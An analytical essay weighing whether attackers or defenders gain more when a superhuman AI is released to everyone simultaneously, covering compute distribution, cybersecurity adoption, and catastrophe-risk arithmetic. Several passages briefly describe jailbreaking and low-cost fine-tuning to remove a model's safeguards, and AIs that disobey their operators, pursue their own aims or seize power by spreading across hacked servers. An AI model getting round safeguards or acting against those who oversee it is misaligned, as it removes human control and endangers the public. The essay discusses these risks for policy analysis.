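# Releasing a superhuman AI to everyone at once: what attackers and defenders could do with equal access

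## What the question assumes

In this scenario, an AI system more capable than the best human experts becomes available to the whole public on a single day. People who want to do harm and people who want to prevent it would get access at the same time. Writers on AI have argued since 2015 about which side would win. Some expect the defenders to win, because most people mean well and would use their AIs against the few who don't. Others think that one careless or malicious user could do damage that no number of well-meaning users could undo.

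The argument bears on decisions that companies and governments already face. Developers have published models that anyone may download, from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to the timeline in Lambert's Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (2026). In July 2026 nearly 150 companies signed a letter against new restrictions on such models. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* supported the letter but conceded that nobody can recall a model after publication.

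### Superhuman, at once, equal

A superhuman AI here means one that outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work. Machines have long beaten people in single fields. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, pointed out in a 2016 post that a $30 toy will beat you at chess (reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). But a chess program doesn't help an attacker. The scenario requires a broad range of skills because a serious attack on a hospital, for example, involves finding a flaw in its software, writing code that exploits the flaw, deceiving a member of staff, and hiding the traces. A system that could do all of this could replace a team that most malicious individuals could never recruit.

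The definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Much of the older literature is about far more capable systems, and an argument that holds for an AI vastly beyond human understanding may fail for one that is somewhat better than a good specialist.

"At once" means that every user gets the full capability on the same day, so defenders have no head start over attackers. In a staged release, access widens in steps, usually starting with defenders or vetted users. The developer will have had the model for some time before release, if only to train and test it. The scenario assumes that the developer gives nobody else early access and holds no stronger model in reserve.

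That last assumption departs from present practice. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best downloadable ones. He relies on this gap because it leaves time to warn people and prepare if a dangerous ability appears in a closed model first. Releasing the strongest model to everyone at once would eliminate that time.

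Equal access means that everyone may use the same system with the same abilities enabled, but they may still be in unequal positions. Suppose a hospital's IT administrator and an extortionist get the model at the same time. The extortionist can start using it to attack the hospital within the hour. The administrator may need permission before giving it access to patient records, and has a few hundred other machines to protect.

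### Forms of release

Most people use AI models such as Claude and GPT through a hosted service. The model stays on the company's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone can run, copy and alter the model. Strictly, open source also includes the training data and code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. For questions of misuse, the weights matter most. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that anyone who has them can repurpose the model without the training data or code.

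A hosted service with safeguards falls well short of the scenario. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop harmful use, but they also hinder honest users. Alexander mentions how quickly Anthropic's Claude Fable stopped helping when a user asked it about biology. A company that refuses such questions from everyone has not released the full capability. If it then makes exceptions for vetted biologists, it has begun a staged release.

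A hosted service without safeguards comes much closer to equal access. Anyone with an internet connection and the money for a subscription gets the same help, whatever they ask for. But the company can still raise the price, cap usage, or close the service after the first disaster, and closing it would take the tool away from defenders as well as attackers.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer cut off access to the model. Özcan and colleagues describe two ways users can get around the safeguards trained into it. They can jailbreak the model by finding requests that get past its refusals, or fine-tune it at low cost by training it a little further on new data. The paper also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. Licence terms offer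 little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway.

Large models need expensive hardware, so the published weights alone would be of little use to somebody with an ordinary laptop. Companies fill this gap by running open-weight models for paying customers. An open-weight release therefore tends to bring hosted services, perhaps in several countries, and closing one leaves the others running. It is the closest available form of release to access that is both equal and irreversible. Özcan and colleagues want developers to avoid going straight to this kind of release, and propose tiers of access in which a model is opened further only on credible evidence that its risks can be managed.

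### How the dispute began

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit that intended to make whatever it developed available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. He expected that "many, many AIs" would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

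In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander replied that Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about. Someone who can direct a superintelligent AI toward evil ends has at least got it under control, which Alexander thought was already more than anyone had a right to expect. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he tests his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wants to finish first, and would win an even race because testing takes time. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a lead, but publication removes that lead because Dr. Amoral can download the work Dr. Good is still testing and switch it on.

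Alexander's conclusion depended on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in a very short time, and on such an AI being difficult to control. He granted that OpenAI's plan would make a good deal of sense if progress were slow and control easy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the first long academic treatment of the question. It distinguishes the control problem, how to build AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. Bostrom expected openness to make the control problem harder. Suppose that a finished AI needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer with a long lead could take that time without being overtaken, but not if its rivals had the same algorithms. The more rivals there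 are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without the safety work. He thought openness would help with the political problem by making it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI.

Bostrom was also not persuaded that many AIs would keep one another in check. If they are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all have the same flaw. This objection is especially strong when an AI is released to everyone at once, because everyone then has a copy of the same model.

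Bostrom and Alexander were not arguing about open weights in the current sense of the term. Bostrom meant the prompt publication of code, algorithms and scientific insights. Alexander has since said that he objected to OpenAI's plan because he assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anybody who had them could become a frontier laboratory. In 2026, people who download a model can use it but lack the computing power to develop it much further. Alexander now describes himself as neutral on open weights. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) makes a similar point about compute, though danielms works for a company that serves such models and so has a stake in the matter. It is unclear how far this reassurance applies to a superhuman model, since a system better than the best AI researchers might help its users get more out of the hardware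 they have.

LeCun was optimistic for a different reason than Altman. In the 2016 post he suggested that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow one whose only purpose was to destroy it. He reasoned that with equal computing power the narrow AI would win, because it could devote all its effort to the fight while the general AI would have to devote some to taking over the world. LeCun tagged the whole post as not really serious, so Muehlhauser did not respond to this part.

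Three years later LeCun made the claim in earnest, in a Facebook exchange with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, among others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. LeCun wrote that a machine designed solely to neutralise a rogue superintelligence would win every time on similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". He compared such systems to a police force with jurisdiction over AIs only. Russell called a related proposal for "protector robots" terrifying. Bengio took Russell to mean that the defensive machines could go wrong in the same way as the machines they were guarding against, but would be armed. Bengio also worried that nobody could rule out a single person unleashing a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed.

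By 2023 the claim had taken its popular form. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a viewer's account of a public debate, paraphrases LeCun as dismissing the danger from malicious users because the good guys will have superior AI.

Of these versions, Altman's appeal to the number of good people fits the scenario best. Releasing the AI to everyone at once rules out the version in which the good side has superior AI. The argument from specialisation does allow for equal resources, but LeCun framed it as a contest between two machines, and it is doubtful that it also holds for people who use machines. A human attacker can specialise too, devoting his whole budget to one hospital or one pathogen, while the defender has to spread resources over everything that might be attacked.

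### How far AI is superhuman today

To illustrate a hard takeoff, Alexander in 2015 imagined an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. The mathematical part has apparently come true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, a newsletter of 26 November, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This report is secondhand. Alexander wrote in August that AIs had become very good at hacking, "maybe superhuman", but Mowshowitz still finds them remarkably bad at writing. On this evidence, AIs match or beat the best people in some fields and trail competent people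 in others, so they are not yet superhuman across most intellectual work. The systems of 2026 also followed years of visible progress rather than a sudden jump from the level of a cow. The public does not have access to the best systems either. According to danielms, the models that laboratories use internally are far ahead of the open-weight ones and the gap is probably widening, whereas Alexander describes a steady gap.

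### What the outcome depends on

Neither side wins a release at once by definition. The result turns on five things:

- The resources that each side can put behind the same AI. Bostrom expected that once everybody had the same algorithms, computing power and data would account for most of the remaining differences between developers. Users of a single model will differ in much the same way, and in money, skill and equipment besides.

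- How many malicious users there are, and how many it takes. Altman's answer works if good users can pool their efforts against bad ones. Bostrom's counterexample is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. The chance of avoiding its release falls with each independent actor who is able to make it, however many others mean well.

- The way attack and defence scale. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to hold off an attacker who spends a given amount. A better AI lowers costs for both, and it may not lower them equally.

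- Speed. An AI might work out a defence within the hour, but a hospital still has to install the repair and a factory still has to make the vaccine. The exposure window is the time between a working attack and a defence that is in place where people need it, and during that time the attacker has a free run.

- Whether the AI obeys. All the talk of attackers and defenders "using" an AI presupposes that they can, as Alexander objected at the start. If the AI acts against the intentions of those who run it and they cannot stop it, which is what loss of control means, then a defender's copy may be as dangerous as an attacker's.

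## What equal access makes equal and what it leaves unequal

What someone can do with an AI depends on the model, the computing power to run it, other assets such as money, data, laboratories and staff, and permission to act. Releasing the model to everyone at once equalises only the first of these. A student and a pharmaceutical company that download it on the same day get the same advice on designing a vaccine, but the student has no laboratory to make it in and no licence to test it on people. An extortionist who wants to lock a hospital's files doesn't need a laboratory or a licence, so the remaining inequalities don't always favour the richer side.

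### Who has the computing power

Inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, determines how many copies a user can run, how fast they work, and how long each can spend on a problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Chinese companies held just over 5%. Its data do not cover every owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, and hospitals and criminals can rent it too, so most users are limited by money unless a cloud company refuses to serve them.

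Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled how this kind of limit shifts as AI gets cheaper. In their model, better chips let the same money buy more computing operations, and better algorithms get more performance from the same number of operations. As a result, more people can afford any given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same money also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect. Large investors therefore tend to reach each new ability first, and have better models by the time an individual can afford it.

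Publishing the weights interrupts this pattern, because it gives people a model they could not have afforded to train. The large companies lose their lead in quality until they train a better model. Pilz and colleagues consider a similar case, in which performance approaches a ceiling and smaller developers catch up. They think large companies might still provide effective defences by running more copies of a model, or faster ones. But they warn that if the large companies' models are little or no better, their success depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. For example, even a very capable protein predictor may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

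Having more compute than an attacker helps most in a direct contest, such as when two sides search the same program for flaws. It helps less if the harmful task takes a fixed amount of compute. Suppose that designing some weapon takes $1 million worth of inference compute. An attacker with $100,000 can't do it this year. As chips and algorithms improve, the price may fall within his budget, and he could then design the weapon even if a large company could afford the same work ten thousand times over.

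### Copying the other side

Altman hoped that many good users would contain the few bad ones. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) considered a more exact version of this idea, asking when a majority can match whatever a minority does. He was thinking of AIs with their own aims rather than human criminals, but much of the reasoning applies to both.

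Jessica Taylor had argued that if such AIs control 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%, people could expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the future. If people divide into 99 groups, each as effective at gaining influence as the AIs, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AIs do. This works only if people can do what the AIs do, so Christiano assumes that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. That influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for.

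His case for the assumption rests on four premises:

1. The long-run outcome depends mainly on whose preferences carry how much weight. Christiano expects groups with different aims to reach bargains that leave no mutual gains unclaimed, so what remains open is which bargain they reach. He mentions extinction as an exception.

2. Preferences carry weight largely because the people or AIs that hold them control resources. Ways of gathering resources are easy to copy. An AI that works for people can make the same investments as one that doesn't, and pay the profits into a different account.

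3. Some strategies depend on help from others who share one's values. A group can copy these if its own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority but a minority cannot copy a majority.

4. People have AI that is as capable as their opponent's and does what they want. Christiano considers this the premise most likely to fail.

Releasing the AI to everyone at once would give people an equally capable AI, but no assurance that it would obey them. They may also be unable to copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to grasp, as Wei Dai pointed out in a reply to the post. Their AI could carry out the strategy for them, but they would have to approve it without understanding it.

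Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to reason with. He lists eleven ways it could fail, some of which favour whoever cares least about the damage. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% cannot copy the threat, because they want the world to survive. An AI that cares only about making paperclips could likewise threaten people with an engineered plague, which would not directly harm it. A reckless group can also profit from dangerous technologies that careful people avoid. Christiano considers recklessness a smaller problem, because he sees the few people who would deliberately try to kill everyone as a greater danger than accidents.

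Other failures arise because most people have other things to do. If AIs with 1% of all resources devote everything they have to gaining influence, while people devote a tenth of theirs, the AIs account for about 9% of the resources used for that purpose. Similarly, a hospital has to treat patients and can spend only a little on security, whereas an extortionist can spend all his time and money on extortion. A small group with one simple aim may also find it easier to coordinate than 99 groups that want different things.

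The most serious difficulty with malicious users is that destruction is not a contest for influence. Someone who releases a pathogen gains nothing that others could match by copying him, since they would only be releasing a second pathogen. Christiano ends by observing that a large coalition need not copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. Only that response is of any use against someone who wants to cause destruction, and it requires defenders to find and block him, which may be much harder than carrying out the attack.

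### What defenders have more of

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks defenders are well placed to do this in software. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Saxe argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more GPUs, the chips that run AI. They also control the software and infrastructure under attack, so they can use AI to check a program before anyone installs it.

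Saxe adds that defenders have more to gain. He argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation, so AI offers it less than it offers defenders, who are losing and have strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. He notes that AI that can help attackers deceive staff has been widely available for a few years without transforming their operations. He concludes that companies should offer strong cybersecurity abilities widely in hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and that American developers should release stronger open-weight models. The first proposal includes monitoring as a safeguard, so it stops short of a release to everyone at once.

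Saxe's short opinion piece gives no figures for how many defenders there are or how much hardware they have. Most of the chips he counts on their side are presumably used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving its customers. That compute would protect a hospital only if someone paid to redirect it. Saxe's point about skilled teams also barely applies to unskilled attackers, for whom a superhuman AI would make the largest difference.

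Defenders' control of their own systems is a sounder advantage. They choose what software to run and can watch everything that happens on their networks, while an intruder has to get what he came for without being noticed. Murphy and Stone, who are otherwise pessimistic, also expect this control to favour defenders in the long run (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). They saw little benefit in the short run, because most of the code in use was already written and the AI systems of 2025 were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. A superhuman AI would presumably be good at both.

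### One attacker and 100,000 targets

Defenders can have far more compute than attackers in total and still have less at the organisation under attack. Suppose attackers have 1 unit of compute and defenders have 99, spread evenly across 100,000 organisations. Each organisation then has 0.00099 units for its defence. If the attackers use their whole unit against one organisation, they have about 1,010 times as much compute as is available to defend it.

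More generally, let R be the ratio of the defenders' total compute to the attackers', N the number of separate targets, and k the offence-defence balance, meaning the number of units of compute a defender must use to hold off one unit of attack. An even spread protects every target only if R/N is at least k. If k is 1, the 99 units protect up to 99 targets. To protect 100,000, k could be no higher than 0.00099. The calculation treats k as constant, although in practice it may change as both sides use more compute.

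Defenders don't have to spread themselves evenly, and the targets may not be separate. The table shows how much this changes.

| Situation | Defenders' units where the attack falls | Attackers' units | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders spread evenly over 100,000 separate systems | 0.00099 | 1 | Attackers, 1,010 to 1 |
| Defenders protect only the 99 most important systems | 1 on those, none elsewhere | 1 | Even on the 99, attackers elsewhere |
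| Defenders notice the attack in time and redirect everything | 99 | 1 | Defenders, 99 to 1 |
| All systems run the same program, and both sides search it for flaws | 99 | 1 | Defenders, 99 to 1 |

Protecting only the most important systems makes sense if compromising a few of them could cause most of the harm, but it leaves small organisations unprotected, and attackers will turn to those. A society can survive losing one organisation in 100,000 to ordinary extortion, though the attackers can then move on to the next. It cannot accept the same failure rate against an attack that only has to succeed once to kill millions.

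Shared software gives the defenders their total advantage back, because once one of them repairs a flaw, it no longer threatens anyone who installs the repair. But if attackers find a flaw first, they can use it to break into every system that runs the program. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a single flaw in Microsoft Windows. As Murphy and Stone recount, it hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a repair two months earlier. Each organisation also has its own passwords, settings and in-house programs, which it has to deal with separately because a repair to the shared software doesn't change them.

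### Acting within the law

Defenders can redirect all their compute to the place under attack only if they have permission to act there. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, 2025), a post written partly with AI, discusses this problem as part of a larger question, whether AI that obeys its owners could stop another AI from seizing power. People and companies that run a defensive AI are liable for what it does, so it has to obey the law, while an attacker's AI can spread to any server it breaks into and hire people with money from hacked accounts. The post offers reasoning rather than evidence, but its legal point applies equally to human attackers.

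Barten and Martin consider the legal forms a defensive AI might take. A private security company can protect its clients' servers but can do little outside them. A police force has wider powers, but only on its own territory and after somebody has broken a law. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war, and a secret service runs a similar risk if anyone discovers its actions. An AI that takes over the functions of a state could do whatever the constitution allows, but the public might not accept it. Governments could loosen the rules for defensive AI, but the looser rules could themselves threaten citizens, and Barten and Martin expect them to be hard to pass.

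In the hospital's case, a security company might trace the extortionist to a rented server in another country before he attacks. The company isn't allowed to break in and switch the server off, but it can warn the hospital, ask the hosting company to act, or call the police, who then have to ask their counterparts abroad. Each step takes time, even if the AI traced the server in seconds.

Acting legally also brings advantages. Barten and Martin mention money, staff, channels of communication, public credibility and help from the authorities. The threat of arrest also deters some attackers. Murphy and Stone write that investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as the malware they reuse, the hours they work and the way they name files. They expect AI to remove many of these clues, because it can write new code for each attack, operate around the clock, and reveal nothing about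 a user whose identity it was never given. Defenders will find new ways to trace attacks, but Murphy and Stone expect attackers to benefit in the short term from being harder to identify.

Barten and Martin also extend the problem of many targets to whole fields of defence. Their "single domain theorem" holds that if attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, good defences in all the others don't help. This follows almost directly from the definitions. It matters only if such a field exists, and their most plausible candidate is an exceptionally deadly biological weapon.

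### Organisations that adopt late

Defenders also need approval within their own organisations and, unlike attackers, have to keep services running while they make changes. A security update can conflict with other software or take an essential system offline.

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had security staff and regular audits. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, whose staff installed the fix within days but overlooked one application on an old part of the network. Attackers got in on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans. The company noticed the intrusion on 30 July. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic updates and an accurate inventory of machines, but Equifax had done neither. Murphy and Stone think that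 an AI that continuously catalogued the company's systems would probably have found the forgotten application, but Equifax would first have had to install one.

Murphy and Stone call companies like this trailing-edge organisations. They rely on old software, have too few security staff, and are slow to install updates. Discussions of whether AI favours attack or defence apply reasonably well to a company such as Google, which can quickly turn new research into better defences. A company that invests almost nothing in defence will lose whichever side AI favours. Murphy and Stone argue that neglect has often been a reasonable bet, because there were never enough skilled attackers to go after every weak target. They expect AI to end that shortage if criminals can get a model that will help them, which a release to everyone at once would provide.

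Even a free repair can reach its users late. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet, and was simple to repair. Makers of web servers and browsers installed the repair quickly. Owners of industrial control systems and network firewalls had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. If a manufacturer had gone out of business, its customers never got the repair. In a 2025 British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. At that rate, 68,000 of the 100,000 organisations in the example would have no such policy, however quickly the defenders' 99 units of compute produced the repair.

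Newer figures show some progress on basic security and slow adoption of AI. The British technology ministry, DSIT, and the interior ministry, the Home Office, surveyed organisations between August and December 2025 for their *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). They found that 47% of businesses required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, up from the 40% that Murphy and Stone reported. Only 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it for any purpose. A quarter of businesses had a formal plan for responding to an attack, but the share was 76% among large businesses and 21% among the smallest, so a defence that depends on a quick response would leave out most small firms.

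The survey also lends some support to Saxe's view that disaster is not imminent. The share of businesses that reported a breach or attack in the previous year was unchanged at 43%, and the share reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. For the typical affected business, the most disruptive incident cost nothing. These figures miss attacks that nobody noticed, and they predate the models of 2026. They also help explain why many firms invest little in security. Murphy and Stone found that companies tend to spend more only after an attack, and that modernising old systems can then take years. They worried that there would be too few specialists to handle a sudden wave of attacks. A superhuman AI could do much of the specialists' work, but a firm that had never used one would still have to decide whether to trust it with access to its systems.

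## How few malicious users could cause a catastrophe

A society can live with some successful extortion, but if an attack could kill millions of people, stopping 99 out of 100 still leaves a catastrophe. The ratio of good people to bad is therefore a poor guide to the risk from such attacks, even though Altman was right that good people far outnumber bad ones.

### When one success is enough

The risk depends on how many serious attempts people make and how likely each one is to succeed. Let n be the number of serious attempts in some period and s the chance that any one of them succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − s. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

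P = 1 − (1 − s)^n

Suppose a billion people use the AI, and each year one in 100 million of them seriously tries to cause a catastrophe with it. That gives ten attempts a year. The table shows the risk for three success rates. All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Risk in one year (10 attempts) | Risk in ten years (100 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
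| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

In this example, one user in 100 million intends harm. If only 100 million people used the AI, the same ratio would mean one attempt a year instead of ten, and at a success rate of 1% the annual risk would be 1%. If all 8 billion people used it, there would be 80 attempts a year and the annual risk would be 55%.

If the number of attempts rises tenfold, well-meaning users have to cut the success rate about tenfold to keep the risk of catastrophe the same. With ten attempts a year, they would have to hold the success rate to about one in 100,000 to keep the risk below 1% over a century.

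### Testing the formula

The formula treats attempts as independent, but they may all depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cheap way of killing millions exists, in which case each attempt succeeds one time in ten, and a 90% chance that no such method exists. The average success rate is 1%, as in the middle row of the table, but the risk over ten years is 10% rather than 63%, because there is a 90% chance that every attempt fails. After ten failed attempts in the first year, the chance that the method exists would fall from 10% to about 4%.

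The police may also stop people before they act. If each attempt would otherwise have a 10% chance of success, stopping 90% of them lowers the annual risk from 65% to 10%, and stopping 99% lowers it to 1%. Plotters often expose themselves when they recruit helpers or buy equipment. If an AI replaced their accomplices, there would be fewer people who might reveal the plot.

The success rate can also change over time. Attackers can study earlier failures, and when everyone has the same model, instructions that work for one user are likely to work for the next. If the success rate starts at 1% and doubles every year, the risk of at least one success over four years is 79%, compared with 33% if the rate stays at 1%. Defenders learn too, and if they halve the rate every year instead, the total risk levels off at about 18%, however long the attempts continue.

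### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot un-invent a technology.

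To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to produce. In this scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would have made the discovery anyway. A government could close the physics departments, but it could not get rid of all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists, and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

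Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves.

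Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Easy nukes (type 1).** Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction.

- **Safe first strike (type 2a).** Powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon, for instance because whoever strikes first survives.

- **Worse global warming (type 2b).** A great many ordinary people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up.

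- **Surprising strangelets (type 0).** A technology has a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident. The name comes from a hypothetical particle experiment that converts the whole planet into another form of matter.

Giving everyone a superhuman AI could contribute to any of these, but the outcome depends on a handful of malicious users only in the first. The number needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how much damage each can do. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities there would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

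Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Worldwide that would be over 8,000 people, though he offers no data for the figure. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk of this type by only 5–10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. One user might be able to kill a million people, or ten million, or everyone alive, and each power of ten is about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers reduces their combined destructive power by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, that reduction would prevent a catastrophe in 5–10% of cases.

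Theect of dissuading attackers depends on how often attempts succeed. If most attempts fail, dissuading even one attacker is well worth it. For example, when 1% of attempts succeed, cutting ten attempts a year to five almost halves the annual risk. But if almost any attempt would succeed, five attackers are as dangerous as ten. This also limits what deterrence can do, because some attackers would act even if they were certain that the police would catch them.

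Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### How long a civilisation might last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used nearly the same formula to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, suggests that they develop biotechnology before they can settle other planets, and that somebody then uses it to destroy them. The chance that a civilisation survives for y years is

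C = (1 − p)^(Ey)

If E people, groups or states can end civilisation, and each has a chance p of doing so in a given year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(Ep) years. With ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, Ep would be 0.1 and civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about seven years.

Sotos estimates that about two people can end civilisation today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise that number, he counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. There were over 1.5 million, and almost 180,000 of them had contributed to at least five papers. He then supposed that a few new inventions could give 10,000 people the ability to end civilisation. If each of them had a one in ten million chance per year of using it, civilisation would have a 1% chance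 of ending within ten years and a 50% chance of ending within about 700.

If everyone had the ability to end civilisation, its survival would require almost perfect restraint. With a billion such users, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if each user's chance of ending it in any given year were less than one in a trillion.

But access to an AI would not be enough to include someone in E. Sotos counts only people who can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale despite any defences. Most of his 180,000 authors would not meet that standard either. He also assumes that the weapon never fails and that E and p stay constant, although a narrow escape would presumably change both.

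Sotos argues that if p varies around its average, the prospects are worse than his formula suggests. This is true if p varies between people, since one person determined to act outweighs thousands who never would. But if we are instead uncertain about how dangerous the world is as a whole, he is wrong, because some of the possibilities are very safe and raise the average chance of surviving for a long time.

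### Users who mean well

Well-intentioned users could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose 100 researchers use the AI and each discovers a method that helps treat a disease but also reveals how to make it spread. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each researcher has a 1% chance of concluding the opposite and publishing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 63%.

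When any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits acts for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. In Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, for example, somebody who objects to the ban on physics publishes the secret, believing this will do more good than harm. Adding well-meaning users increases this risk, because each of them might make the same mistake.

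Groups can reduce the danger if their members agree not to act alone. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives a recent example. Some scientists had been working towards mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the usual molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Many of these scientists then helped publish a warning and gave up the work. They belonged to a small field and could talk to one another, unlike a billion members of the public. If the public all consulted the same AI on whether to publish something, their mistakes would no longer be independent, so good advice could prevent all of them and bad advice could mislead everyone at once.

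The unilateralist's curse also applies to the companies that build AI, since any one of them can release a superhuman model that all the others consider too dangerous.

### People with the motive and people with the ability

Few people have both the wish and the skill to cause mass death. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that new technology could put such destruction within reach of individuals who lack the skill. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies this argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

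Suppose that in a population of a billion, 10,000 people could make a weapon capable of killing millions and 1,000 would want to use one. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.01. The true number may be lower, since someone who has trained for ten years as a virologist usually has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. If an AI gave everyone the skill, all 1,000 people with the motive would be able to make the weapon, which is 100,000 times the expected number without the AI.

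This calculation exaggerates what an AI could do on its own, because advice does not supply a laboratory or materials. It also leaves out less extreme motives. Nielsen points out that many people want power over others, and thinks competition for it could push them to use dangerous levels of force even if they do not want to end the world.

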